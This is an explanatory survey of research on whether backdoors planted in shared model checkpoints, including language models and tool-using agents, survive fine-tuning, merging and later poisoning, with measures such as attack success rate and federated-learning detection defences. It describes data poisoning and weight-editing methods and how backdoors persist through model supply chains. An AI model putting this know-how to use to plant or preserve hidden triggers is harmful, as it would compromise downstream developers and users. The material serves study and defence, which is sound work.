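# Whether backdoors in released model checkpoints survive later modification by other parties

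## How released models are changed by others and how backdoor survival is measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests seldom reveal the backdoor. Researchers began planting backdoors in image classifiers around 2017 and have since planted them in language models, image generators and agents (language models that act through tools such as a file system or an email account).

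Few developers train a large model from scratch. Most download a model that someone else has released, adapt it to their own purpose and often release the result. This reuse makes backdoors harder to contain, because developers can unknowingly build on a model that has one. Each round of changes may remove the backdoor, weaken it or leave it intact, and someone may also add a second one. Researchers can only find out which of these happens by experiment, and the results are easy to misread without some idea of how models are passed on and what the usual measures count.

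### How a checkpoint passes from hand to hand

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights that others can download, change and redistribute. Hugging Face is the main public website for sharing checkpoints. It had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing a model's ancestry.

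The most thorough way to adapt a checkpoint is full fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on new data and every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. If a layer of the original model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension called the rank. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The developer can publish this adapter as a small separate file, or add BA into W and publish a complete new checkpoint. As long as the adapter stays separate, the original W is unchanged and still contains anything hidden in it.

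Merging needs no training at all. It combines the weights of several models arithmetically, usually models that share an ancestor. In one common method, as Bin Adil and Aamir set it out, the merged weights are

W_merged = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀) + …

where W₀ is the common ancestor, W₁ and W₂ are its descendants and the λs are mixing weights. With each λ at 0.5, the merged model keeps half of each parent's departure from the ancestor. Two lighter changes are also common. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory, and a re-upload may alter nothing except the file format or the name. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three groups which mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

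Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of 2,556,240 public models on 3 February 2026 and found that 750,495 of them (29%) had a stated parent model. The family network they built from these records includes 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. A separate audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), found a similar share, 29.6% of 1.92 million models. The true share of models derived from others is probably much higher. Uploaders can leave the parent field blank and nobody checks what they enter, so a model without a stated parent may be an original or may have a parent that was never recorded.

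Long chains of derived models exist but are rare. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found some that were nearly 40 generations below their earliest recorded ancestor. The family of a language model from IBM's Granite series is more ordinary, with 147 members over five generations. IBM's base model had eighteen direct children, and only two of these had children of their own. Counting fine-tuning links alone, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 parent–child pairs, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Among the popular models whose ancestry Longpre and colleagues had people check by hand, 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation. A backdoor in a widely used base model therefore typically has to survive one or two rounds of changes to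 reach most users.

Information about a model's history tends to be lost as others modify it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card, the document that describes the model to its users, is on average about twice as long as its child's. This loss matters for defence as well as record-keeping. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites earlier work in which attack prompts tuned on a base model transferred better to its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models did. It also cites a backdoor detector that is less accurate when the base model's weights are unavailable.

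Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026, is a commercial example of such a chain. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pretraining it on a large body of mostly code, then added a short phase of supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi after users found references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. Cursor says that the base accounts for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model, and that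 Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites Composer 2 as an example of the workflow that an upstream attacker could exploit, but does not suggest that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

### What a backdoor consists of

A backdoor is a link, trained or edited into a model, between a trigger and a behaviour that the attacker has chosen. The model does not show this behaviour on ordinary inputs. The trigger is a feature of the input that activates the backdoor, such as a small pattern in an image, an unusual word in a prompt, or the language in which a user writes. The target is the behaviour the trigger is meant to produce. For a classifier this is a wrong label, for an image generator a particular picture, and for an agent an action such as deleting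 a file.

Attackers plant backdoors in two main ways. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the target to the training data, and the model learns the pairing alongside its normal task. Anyone who supplies part of the data can do this without controlling the model. The other way is to change the weights directly. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, BadEdit, which treats the backdoor as a piece of knowledge to write into selected layers of a language model. For image generators, *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts methods that fine-tune part of the model on poisoned examples with EvilEdit, which computes the required change to certain matrices and needs neither training nor data. Wang and colleagues also point out that contributors to public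 model sites do not coordinate, so several backdoors can accumulate in one checkpoint without anyone planning it.

### Why later training can remove earlier learning

A neural network stores old and new learning in the same weights. Training on a new task changes those weights and can cause performance on earlier tasks to collapse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Backdoors can be forgotten too. In clean fine-tuning, which is further training on data with no poisoned examples, the trigger never appears, so nothing in the data maintains its link to the target. Cui and colleagues report that a conventional backdoor in a language model worked on 100% of triggered inputs before clean fine-tuning on the task it targeted, and on 70% afterward.

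Forgetting is not automatic, though, and a little calculus shows why. Write L_b for the backdoor loss, a number that is low when triggered inputs reliably lead to the target. Let g_b be its gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it fastest, and g_c the same for the loss on clean data. One small training step of size η on clean data then changes the backdoor loss roughly as follows:

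L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the clean step strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the step weakens it, and if they are at right angles, the step leaves it unchanged. Zhan and colleagues use a similar analysis to explain why some backdoors outlast fine-tuning. But the approximation covers only a single small step, and the gradients shift over the thousands of steps in a training run, so it offers a reason why survival differs but cannot predict by how much.

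Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that a backdoor differs from an ordinary task because it ties a rare condition to an action while leaving the model's other behaviour unchanged. Later training can therefore damage only part of this link, so a model may still recognise the trigger after it has stopped carrying out the action.

### The measures

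The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target. Its counterpart is the false trigger rate (FTR), the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model produces the target anyway. With x for an ordinary input, x + t for the same input with the trigger added, and y for the target:

ASR = P(model output on x + t is y)

FTR = P(model output on x is y)

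A working backdoor has a high attack success rate (ASR) and a false trigger rate (FTR) near zero. If both are high, the model misbehaves with or without the trigger, and testers will notice.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model handles correctly or, for an agent, the share of ordinary tasks it completes. It should be reported alongside ASR because training that wrecks a model will usually wreck its backdoor as well. A backdoor can also work reliably in a model that performs too badly for anyone to use, in which case it is not much of a threat. Huang and colleagues produced several models with an ASR of 100% that could complete no more than 8% of their ordinary tasks.

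Retention measures survival as the attack success rate (ASR) after a later modification divided by the ASR before it. Suppose a model is released with a backdoor whose ASR is 96%. A second party injects another backdoor, and the ASR of the first drops to 60%. In a parallel run from the same checkpoint, the second party trains for equally long on clean data only, and the first backdoor's ASR drops to 90%.

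| | ASR of the first backdoor | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 96% | – |
| After equally long clean training | 90% | 90 / 96 = 0.94 |
| After a second backdoor | 60% | 60 / 96 = 0.63 |

The first backdoor's attack success rate fell by 36 points in all. Clean training of the same length accounts for six of those points, so only the other 30 count as overwriting, the additional loss caused by the second backdoor. Without the parallel clean run, an experimenter would attribute all 36 points to the second backdoor. The control is informative only if the attack success rate remains well above zero after clean training. If clean training alone had lowered it to 4% and the second backdoor had lowered it to 2%, the two-point gap would be almost no evidence of how the backdoors interact.

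Chance matters because a model that ignores the trigger can still produce the target. In a classifier with ten equally common classes, about one image in ten belongs to the target class, so if the test set includes those images, an ASR of 10% means nothing is left of the backdoor. Subtracting this 10% floor from every figure in the invented case gives a retention of 50/86, or 0.58, after the second backdoor and 80/86, or 0.93, after clean training. For an agent whose target is a specific malicious command, the floor is close to zero, so the raw figures can be used without this correction.

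Retention also doesn't show how reliable a backdoor was at release. A backdoor whose ASR falls from 20% to 18% has a retention of 0.90 but was never reliable, while one that falls from 100% to 50% has a retention of only 0.50 but still works half the time. Because ASR cannot exceed 100%, it also doesn't distinguish between two backdoors that succeed every time at release, even if one gives the target output barely enough probability to succeed and the other gives it much more. The first will fail sooner, and the backdoor loss measures this difference in probability.

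Sample size limits the precision of these measurements. Zhan and colleagues test each model on 100 triggered inputs, which is typical for agents because every test is slow. A measured ASR of 60% then has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a 30-point gap from noise but not a one-point change. Studies also define success differently. Zhan and colleagues check whether the agent issues one particular command, whereas Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, read the answers by hand and judge whether they are harmful. Raw ASR is therefore at best roughly comparable between studies. Retention is somewhat more comparable because it measures a model against its own earlier state.

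### The possible fates of a backdoor

To tell what has become of a backdoor, an experimenter has to measure how often the old trigger still produces the old target, and also check whether the trigger now produces something else and whether more training brings the old behaviour back.

| Fate | Old trigger, old target | Old trigger, newer target | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | About as often as before | At chance | – |
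| Weakened | Less often, but above chance | At chance | – |
| Rerouted | Rarely | Often | – |
| Dormant | About zero | About zero | The old behaviour returns |
| Erased | At chance | At chance | The old behaviour stays away |

Huang and colleagues observed rerouting in tool-using agents. Rerouting makes the model no safer, but it looks like erasure to anyone who measures only the old backdoor's attack success rate.

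The thresholds separating these outcomes are conventions. In their main analysis, Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as persistent if its original attack still succeeds more than 15% of the time, and as erased if it succeeds 5% of the time or less and no rerouting has occurred. A backdoor that drops from 100% to 16% thus counts as persistent, with a retention of 0.16. For cases they classify from a different set of measurements, the threshold for persistence is 50%. They also check for persistence before rerouting, so a trigger that sometimes produces the old action and sometimes the new one counts as persistent. These choices are defensible, but a result such as "half the backdoors persisted" means little unless the reader knows the threshold.

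Erased and dormant backdoors are the hardest to tell apart, because measuring ASR on the checkpoint as it stands cannot distinguish them. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training, which teaches a language model to favour the answers people prefer, brought a backdoor's ASR to nearly zero, and they argue that it deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. To show that a backdoor is dormant, an experimenter has to train the model further and see whether the behaviour returns, then give the same training to a model that never had the backdoor. If the second model ends up with the same ASR, the new training planted the behaviour afresh rather than reviving it. A verdict of "erased" is always provisional, because it covers only the kinds of further training that somebody has tried.

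## Many triggers injected in turn into one image classifier

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, first posted in January 2024 and later revised) tested how later backdoors affect earlier ones. The experiment added backdoors with ten different triggers to a small image classifier, one after another, and tested all of them after each addition. Most of the old backdoors weakened or stopped working as new ones went in, but one seems to have recovered when a backdoor with a similar trigger followed it. The paper's account of its method contradicts itself in several places, which limits how much we can conclude from these results about released checkpoints.

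### The triggers and the schedule

The classifier was ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters. It classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, with 50,000 training images. Li and colleagues took their triggers from earlier attacks.

| Trigger | What it does to the image |
|---|---|
| OnePixel | Changes a single pixel |
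| BadNets | Adds a small fixed checkerboard |
| Trojan | Adds a fixed pattern that an optimizer has tuned |
| Adv | Adds the BadNets checkerboard, altered by noise designed to mislead a classifier |
| Blend | Lays a faint pattern over the whole picture |
| SIG | Adds wave-like stripes |
| Smooth | Adds a smooth disturbance across the picture |
| Nash | Recolours the picture, like a photo filter |
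| Dynamic | Adds an optimized pattern that differs from picture to picture |
| WaNet | Warps the picture slightly |

The researchers trained the classifier in rounds of ten epochs (passes through the training images). They injected OnePixel in the first round, BadNets in the second, Trojan in the third, and so on, starting each round from the previous round's weights. They meant this procedure, called sequential injection, to imitate a user who downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it.

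### Old backdoors lost and recovered

The results form a matrix. According to its caption, each row is a training stage, named after the trigger injected at that stage, and each column is a trigger used in testing. The cell where a trigger's row meets its own column gives its ASR immediately after injection, and the cells below it give the ASR after each later injection. The cells above it give the ASR before the trigger was injected, so a high figure there means that the trigger activates some other backdoor.

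OnePixel's ASR fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after the BadNets injection and to 2.48% after the Trojan injection, retentions of 0.45 and 0.03. The final figure is well below the 10% chance floor, so the test probably left out images of the target class. Li and colleagues report a similar decline for almost all the triggers.

The researchers single out BadNets as the exception, because its ASR had dropped to 45% and injecting Dynamic brought it back to 100%. Their explanation is that the BadNets, Trojan and Dynamic patterns have similar distributions of pixel values, so training on one may preserve or reactivate another. They explain cross-activation, where one backdoor's trigger sets off the behaviour of another, in the same way. Cross-activation is strongest between Trojan and Dynamic, whose triggers are both produced by an optimizer, with success rates of 93.66% in one direction and 79.18%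 in the other. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how similar any two triggers are, either in their pixels or in the network's response to them, so it cannot be used to predict which backdoors will preserve or activate each other.

Another problem with the recovery figures is that Li and colleagues use them twice. In describing cross-activation, they list the success rates in the BadNets row as 100% for BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic, 56% for Adv, 45% for Smooth and 38.51% for Nash. If the caption is right, that row describes a single model, which had learned only OnePixel and BadNets, tested with each trigger in turn. Yet a few sentences later they give 45% and 100% as the success rates of the BadNets backdoor before and after the Dynamic injection.

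The numbers make more sense as the success rate of the BadNets backdoor after each later injection. If the caption is right, a model that had learned a small checkerboard responded every time to Blend, a faint overlay on the whole picture that it had never seen. If the numbers instead track BadNets through the injections in the order listed, it worked on every triggered image through Trojan and Blend, fell to 56% after Adv and 45% after Smooth, returned to 100% after Dynamic, and then fell to 38.51% after Nash. Under the caption's reading, there was no such recovery, because the 45% and 100% come from two different triggers tested on the same early model.

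Cross-activation can be short-lived too. In a separate experiment, the researchers blended four triggers into one and trained a model on the mixture. Nash, one of the four, worked on its own 96.70% of the time early in training and 52.86% at the end. Blend and SIG, which were not in the mixture, set off the backdoor only for a while in the middle of training. A matrix of snapshots taken every ten epochs may show such effects before they fade.

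### All ten triggers at once

Li and colleagues also put all ten triggers into the same training data, each on its own set of images. They tried three ways of choosing the target: one class shared by every trigger, the class that follows the image's true class in the list, and a class picked at random for each trigger. With poisoned images making up 10% of the data, or 500 images per trigger, the average ASR over four network designs was 98.50% with the shared target, 88.04% with the next class and 86.40% with random targets. For ResNet-18 with a shared target, the ten triggers averaged 97.95% in one model and 97.96% in separate models, and accuracy on ordinary images differed by about a quarter of a percentage point.

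The network can hold ten backdoors at once, so if it loses nine of them when they are injected one at a time, the cause is not a lack of capacity. The difference is whether the training data still includes the examples for earlier triggers when later ones are added.

When the researchers cut the poisoned share to 0.2%, which leaves ten images per trigger, the averages dropped to 33.25%, 2.97% and 23.28%. They attribute the drop to weak triggers rather than to interference. The differences between triggers support this explanation, since Dynamic still reached 90.28% with a shared target while OnePixel reached only 10.64%.

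### Contradictions in the method

The results with all ten triggers at once expose the most serious contradiction. In the paper's formula for sequential injection, each new attacker takes the previous training set and replaces some of its clean images with poisoned copies:

D_new = (D_old − S) ∪ P

D_old is the previous training set, S is the batch of clean images that the attacker picks, and P is the same batch with the new trigger and label. Only clean images leave the set, so the OnePixel examples should still have been there in the third round, when OnePixel's ASR fell to 2.48%. But OnePixel reached an ASR of between 76.40% and 94.53% on the same network when all ten triggers were in the data together. Ten epochs were also enough to teach a new trigger, since ASR straight after injection was 91.85% for OnePixel and 100% for BadNets.

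Although the formula implies that earlier triggers' examples stayed in the training data, each round most likely contained only the newest trigger's examples. If so, the experiment resembles a chain of released checkpoints, because a later developer has no access to an earlier attacker's data. If the formula is accurate, the finding is much stronger and much harder to explain, because the new triggers would have destroyed a backdoor whose examples were still in the training data.

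Li and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of which images the attackers poison. In their threat model, successive attackers poison the same images, stacking one trigger on another. In their method section, the attackers use separate images that were all clean beforehand. Stacking would matter because an image with both an old and a new trigger carries the new label. If the targets differ, training on these images teaches the model to connect the old trigger with the new target. If the targets are the same, it reinforces the old backdoor.

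It is also unclear which of the three labelling schemes produced the matrix, and the interpretation of BadNets' recovery depends on it. If all the triggers shared one target, a model that had completely forgotten BadNets and then learned Dynamic could score 100% on the BadNets test by mistaking the checkerboard for a Dynamic pattern. The researchers do not report the control that would rule this out, a model that learned Dynamic but never BadNets, so the 100% cannot count as evidence that a dormant backdoor became active again.

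The results cover only one of about 3.6 million possible injection orders. OnePixel was injected first and is also one of the weaker triggers, so its collapse could reflect how early it was injected, its weakness or the particular triggers that followed. The number of triggers is also uncertain, because the text gives ten and the caption numbers them one to nine. This doesn't affect the OnePixel figures, which come from the first three rounds, but it makes the claim that almost all the triggers declined less precise.

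Finally, there is no parallel run on clean data, so the losses cannot yet be attributed to overwriting. Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of what such a run might have shown. Li and colleagues took a model with all ten backdoors and a shared target and fine-tuned it on 500 clean images. OnePixel fell only from 94.83% to 88.51%, while BadNets fell from 100% to 28.12%. Under sequential injection, however, OnePixel vanished almost at once. The comparison is loose, because fine-tuning on 500 images is a much lighter treatment than whole rounds on the full training set. Still, it suggests that OnePixel did not fade simply because training no longer included its trigger, and that the new triggers caused part of the loss.

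### Why some simultaneous attackers fail

Other researchers have studied attackers who poison the same data at the same time, with conflicting results. In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) had each attacker add images to a shared pool, using their own trigger and target, and then trained a classifier on the pool. On CIFAR-10, a single attacker succeeded 89.8% of the time. With 100 attackers, the average success rate was 12.1%, barely above the 10% expected by chance in their test. Success rates collapsed in the same way on three other image datasets. Datta and Shadbolt call this the backfiring effect and suggest that it gives models a natural defence.

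Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found that multiple backdoors can mostly coexist in one model. They ran seven known attacks together on CIFAR-10, each with a different target, and poisoned no image twice. The average ASR was 79.20% when each attack was run on a separate model and 81.12% when all seven were run on the same model.

| | Triggers | Targets | Poisoned images per trigger | Average ASR alone | Average ASR together |
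|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Ten different kinds | One shared | 500 when together | 97.96% | 97.95% |
| Datta and Shadbolt | 100 of one kind | Random | 264 | 89.8% | 12.1% |
| Alex and colleagues | Seven different kinds | All different | 25 to 1,500 | 79.20% | 81.12% |

Every row uses the same dataset, and the first two also use the same network. The number of attackers doesn't explain the collapse either. The 100 attackers together poisoned 44% of the pool, but in another of Datta and Shadbolt's tests, five attackers with about 300 poisoned images each also averaged under 7%. Having too few images per trigger is not a good explanation either, because Li and colleagues still averaged 65.67% with random targets and only 50 images per trigger.

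Every trigger in Datta and Shadbolt's main experiments is a scatter of randomly coloured pixels, which covered about half the picture in the five-attacker test. A network can easily learn to recognise such noise as a trigger, but to give the right label it must also learn which attacker's trigger it is. When all five attackers chose the same target label, the network no longer had to tell their triggers apart, and the attackers' average rose to 94%.

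The results of Li and colleagues contain a small version of the same conflict, between BadNets, a checkerboard trigger, and Adv, an altered copy of it. With random targets, BadNets worked 51.61% of the time on average and Adv 41.76%, while each of the other eight triggers reached at least 88%. The rates for BadNets and Adv add up to between 91% and 96% in each of the four networks, as one would expect if the models recognised a checkerboard and split their answers between two targets. Under the other two schemes, both triggers call for the same label on any given image, so their resemblance helps instead of hurting, and both worked more than 90% of the time on average.

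One of Datta and Shadbolt's experiments seems to count against this explanation. They transformed the triggers mathematically to make them as different from each other as possible, and the attacks still failed, even with a shared target. But the classifier correctly labelled well over half of the images with transformed triggers, compared with about one in eight of those with ordinary random triggers at the same density. The transformed triggers may have been too weak for the classifier to learn, in which case their failure has little to do with competition. Either way, a defence is unreliable if it depends on attackers all choosing the same kind of trigger.

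Averages can also hide large effects on individual backdoors. In experiments by Alex and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a single-pixel attack's success rate fell from 67% when it was injected alone to 35% when other backdoors were injected too. On a dataset of German traffic signs, it rose from 1% to 93%. They suspect that a patch attack in the same corner of the image made the network more sensitive to that area. But the same patch attack was present on CIFAR-10, where the single-pixel attack became less effective, so the shared location cannot fully explain the increase.

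The pattern extends to language models. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models of two to three billion parameters on text classification, with three two-word triggers in the training data at once. Each trigger had an ASR of at least 88%, within two percentage points of its ASR when it was the only trigger. Ordinary mistakes alone would give an ASR of about 20%.

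They then compared groups of triggers that the model represents similarly with groups that it represents differently. In a Llama model that had learned one trigger, putting 20 other words between the trigger's two words cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 86.76% to 43.72%. After training with similar triggers, the separated version had an ASR of 86.43%, compared with 45.73% after training with less similar ones. Both groups had the same number of triggers, so the gain came from their similarity. All the triggers had the same target.

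## Two backdoors in one classifier, with the same target or different ones

The ten-trigger sequence did not establish how much of the damage the later backdoors caused or whether their targets mattered. Experiments with only two backdoors are easier to interpret. A second backdoor with a different target weakened the first more than ordinary fine-tuning did, while in another experiment a second backdoor with the same target helped preserve the first. The usual explanation for both results is that a network represents very different triggers in much the same way. Backdoors that do not overlap like this may barely affect one another, as in a face-recognition network that held ten, each added by a direct change to the weights.

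### A second backdoor with a different target

In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated two parties who plant backdoors, one after the other, in the same classifier, again a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The first party used WaNet, the trigger that warps the picture slightly, with class 1 as the target. The second party then trained the model to answer class 0 whenever a picture contained a small pixel pattern. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the model ordinarily instead of adding the second backdoor, a control that the ten-trigger experiment lacked.

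The first backdoor's ASR fell steadily as the model learned the second. It fell clearly less under ordinary fine-tuning, so the second backdoor must have caused part of the loss. The researchers call this the collision effect. They plot it as a pair of curves without stating the ASR at any point, so this test alone gives no retention figure.

Another test in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. The researchers planted a harmless backdoor in a model and gave copies to ten participants, who trained them on their own data. The researchers then combined the trained copies, refreshed the backdoor and repeated the process. Nine participants always trained on clean data. The tenth did the same for 20 rounds, then began adding a backdoor with a different target. The harmless backdoor's success rate then dropped to almost zero in the tenth participant's copy but stayed high in the other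 nine. All ten copies started each round from the same weights, so the nine honest participants serve as a clean-training control. The control is imperfect because the participants had different data, but the tenth participant's first 20 rounds provide a second comparison.

### A second backdoor with the same target

Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, had earlier found the opposite effect for two backdoors that share a target, also using a ResNet and CIFAR-10. Their first trigger was a natural feature of some photographs, a car in front of a striped wall, and their second was a pixel pattern. When they stopped supplying poisoned examples of the first trigger and trained only on clean data, the first backdoor's ASR gradually fell to zero. When they switched to poisoned examples of the second trigger instead, the first backdoor lasted much better.

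This result appeared only after a correction to the way they tested the model. ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. A signal z becomes

(z − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation. During training, the network computes these from the current batch of images. It also stores running averages of them for use after training. When the training data change, the averages drift, and the layers that carry the old backdoor then receive signals on a different scale from the one they learned with. Li and Dai saved the averages from just before the switch and restored them whenever they tested the first backdoor. Without this step, the second backdoor made only a marginal difference.

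The correction is reasonable for studying what the weights retained, but someone who downloads a checkpoint gets the latest averages. In that version, the first backdoor faded almost as fast with the second backdoor as without it. The weights still held much of the link between trigger and target, but a test of the model as released would have missed it. Further training would shift the averages again and might revive the backdoor, but the experiment did not test this.

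Li, Gu and colleagues also restored the old averages in their collision test. When they repeated a version of the test without restoring them, they wrote in the text that they could no longer tell the effects of clean training from those of a new backdoor, but in the caption they called the collision significant either way. The problem mostly concerns image classifiers, because large language models generally rescale each input using its own statistics and store no running averages.

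Li and Dai caution that their finding may not hold for every pair of backdoors. Like the test of BadNets' recovery, their experiment lacks a control model that learned only the later backdoor, so the new backdoor may have been responding to the old trigger. That would be just as dangerous to a user as the old backdoor surviving.

### The shared-region explanation

A classifier turns each image into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in an internal space. Training groups images of the same class together, so ordinary images occupy some parts of the space and leave others nearly empty. Images with triggers are unlike anything in the clean training data, and Li and Dai suggest that backdoors share this property whatever their triggers look like. Li, Gu and colleagues extend the idea to cover both effects. In their account, triggered images tend to land in a shared region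 that ordinary images do not occupy.

Clean data contain no examples from that region, so an attacker can assign it to any class. A second backdoor with the same target reinforces the existing assignment. One with a different target reassigns the region, so the first trigger stops working even though the second attacker never used it.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that only the network's last layer changes. Let h₁ and h₂ be the internal vectors for images with the first and second triggers, and let p_k be the probability that the model currently gives class k for the second trigger. The last layer computes a score for each class and favours the class with the highest score. One training step of size η that teaches the second trigger to produce class y has two effects on the scores for the first trigger:

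- the score of class y changes by η (1 − p_y)(h₁ · h₂)
- the score of every other class k changes by −η p_k (h₁ · h₂)

If the triggers share a region, h₁ · h₂ is large and positive, and the model will probably assign class 1, the first backdoor's target, to the second trigger before anyone has trained it on that trigger. Training it to assign class 0 to the second trigger raises the score of class 0 and lowers the score of class 1 for both triggers, so the backdoors collide. Training it to assign class 1 changes little at first, because p₁ is already close to 1. But as clean training weakens the link, p₁ falls and each new example pushes it back up, which preserves the first backdoor. If h₁ · h₂ is zero, the second backdoor doesn't affect the first, whichever class it targets.

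The explanation therefore predicts rerouting rather than a return to correct answers. Li, Gu and colleagues give one example that fits. Their harmless backdoor used pictures of handwritten characters, which are unfamiliar to a classifier of animals and vehicles. After one client planted a backdoor aimed at class 0, its model put both marked and unmarked characters in class 0, as one would expect if the new backdoor had taken over the whole region for unfamiliar images.

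A new trigger should also activate an existing backdoor before anyone trains the model on that trigger. Li, Gu and colleagues saw something similar when a model with only the attacker's backdoor assigned many handwritten characters to the attacker's target class. This supports the idea of a shared region, but it also makes the missing control in Li and Dai's experiment more important, because the pixel-pattern backdoor could have made the model assign the striped-wall photographs to that backdoor's target class in the same way.

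The region cannot be entirely uniform, though, because the seven backdoors that Alex and colleagues trained together coexisted despite having different targets. A network can evidently divide the region between several targets if the training data mark the boundaries. A second attacker's data do not include the first trigger, so nothing in them keeps that trigger mapped to its original target.

Several parts of the explanation remain untested. The experiment with different targets paired WaNet with a pixel pattern, while the one with the same target paired a natural feature with a pixel pattern, so the difference in results could be partly due to the triggers. A better experiment would test the same pair of triggers with a shared target and with different targets. It would also measure how close the triggers are in the classifier's internal space before the second backdoor is added, and check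 whether closer pairs interfere more. The losses in the ten-trigger sequence would count against the explanation if those triggers shared a target, but it is unclear whether they did.

Research on language models offers some indirect support. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a language model even when their triggers differ. The paper proposes using this similarity to remove an unknown backdoor. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping this also removes the unknown one.

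*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a related defence. The researchers planted their own backdoors in a language model, and these took over the outputs of unknown ones already there. The internal representations of the old and new backdoors also clustered together. The takeover was incomplete until the researchers added a training objective that pulled their own backdoors closer together, which suggests that closeness in the internal space strengthens overwriting. But the researchers attribute the original clustering to the backdoors coming to produce similar answers. If so, the clustering is a result of overwriting, whereas in the shared-region explanation the triggers are close together from the start and this closeness causes the overwriting.

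### Using the collision to find attackers

Both effects have a practical use in federated learning, a way for many parties to train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to selected participants, called clients. Each client trains its copy on private data and returns the changed weights, and the server averages the changes into the next version. The server never sees the data, so a malicious client can train a backdoor into its copy and pass it on to everyone. Defences that flag unusual weight changes often fail because honest clients with unusual data also return unusual changes.

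Li and Dai had the server train the model on a harmless task, giving unfamiliar images randomly assigned labels, before sending it to clients. Clean training should make a client's model forget the task, but if the client adds a backdoor, the model should still give the backdoor's target label to the images that were assigned it. The server therefore suspects clients whose models still reliably label the images assigned to one of the labels.

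This method can wrongly flag honest clients, because networks often classify unfamiliar images confidently but arbitrarily. An honest client's model may happen to favour one class and so look as if it had retained the planted task. In tests by Li, Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Li and Dai's method caught 93% to 97.5% of malicious updates but also flagged 23% to 31% of honest ones.

*Coward*, which Li, Gu and colleagues propose, takes the opposite approach. The server plants a mark, a harmless backdoor with its own trigger and target, and suspects the clients that erase it. Honest training should weaken the mark only a little, whereas a malicious client's backdoor should interfere with it. When a client returns its model, the server restores the averages from when it planted the mark and tests the model on marked images. If the model assigns the mark's target to fewer than 5% of them, the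 server excludes that client's update from the average.

In the basic setting, one attacker used a fixed visible trigger while the other clients trained honestly. The researchers tested the defense on three image datasets, each with three degrees of difference between the clients' data. In all nine combinations, the true positive rate (the share of malicious updates caught) was above 95%, and the false positive rate (the share of honest updates wrongly flagged) was below 10.5%. In their results table, the true positive rate ranges from 98% to 100% and the false positive rate from 1.6% to 9.6%. On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the attacker's ASR in the shared model to about 10%, which is chance level. The model's accuracy on ordinary images was one to two percentage points below that of the most accurate alternative.

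The server flags a client only when the mark has almost stopped working, so the true positive rate also measures how often training with a new backdoor nearly destroyed the old one, and the false positive rate measures how often clean training did. New backdoors reduced the mark to below 5% in at least 98% of cases, while clean training did so in less than 10%. However, the mark is probably easier to destroy than an attacker's backdoor, because the server plants it by training the model briefly on about 1,000 images.

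The collision also occurred when the researchers paired six triggers for the server's mark with three for the attacker, including a natural feature of the photographs that needs no editing. In all 18 pairings, the server caught at least 96.5% of malicious updates, with false positives ranging from 4.6% to 17.3%. The triggers interfered even when they did not look alike, as expected if the two backdoors share a region.

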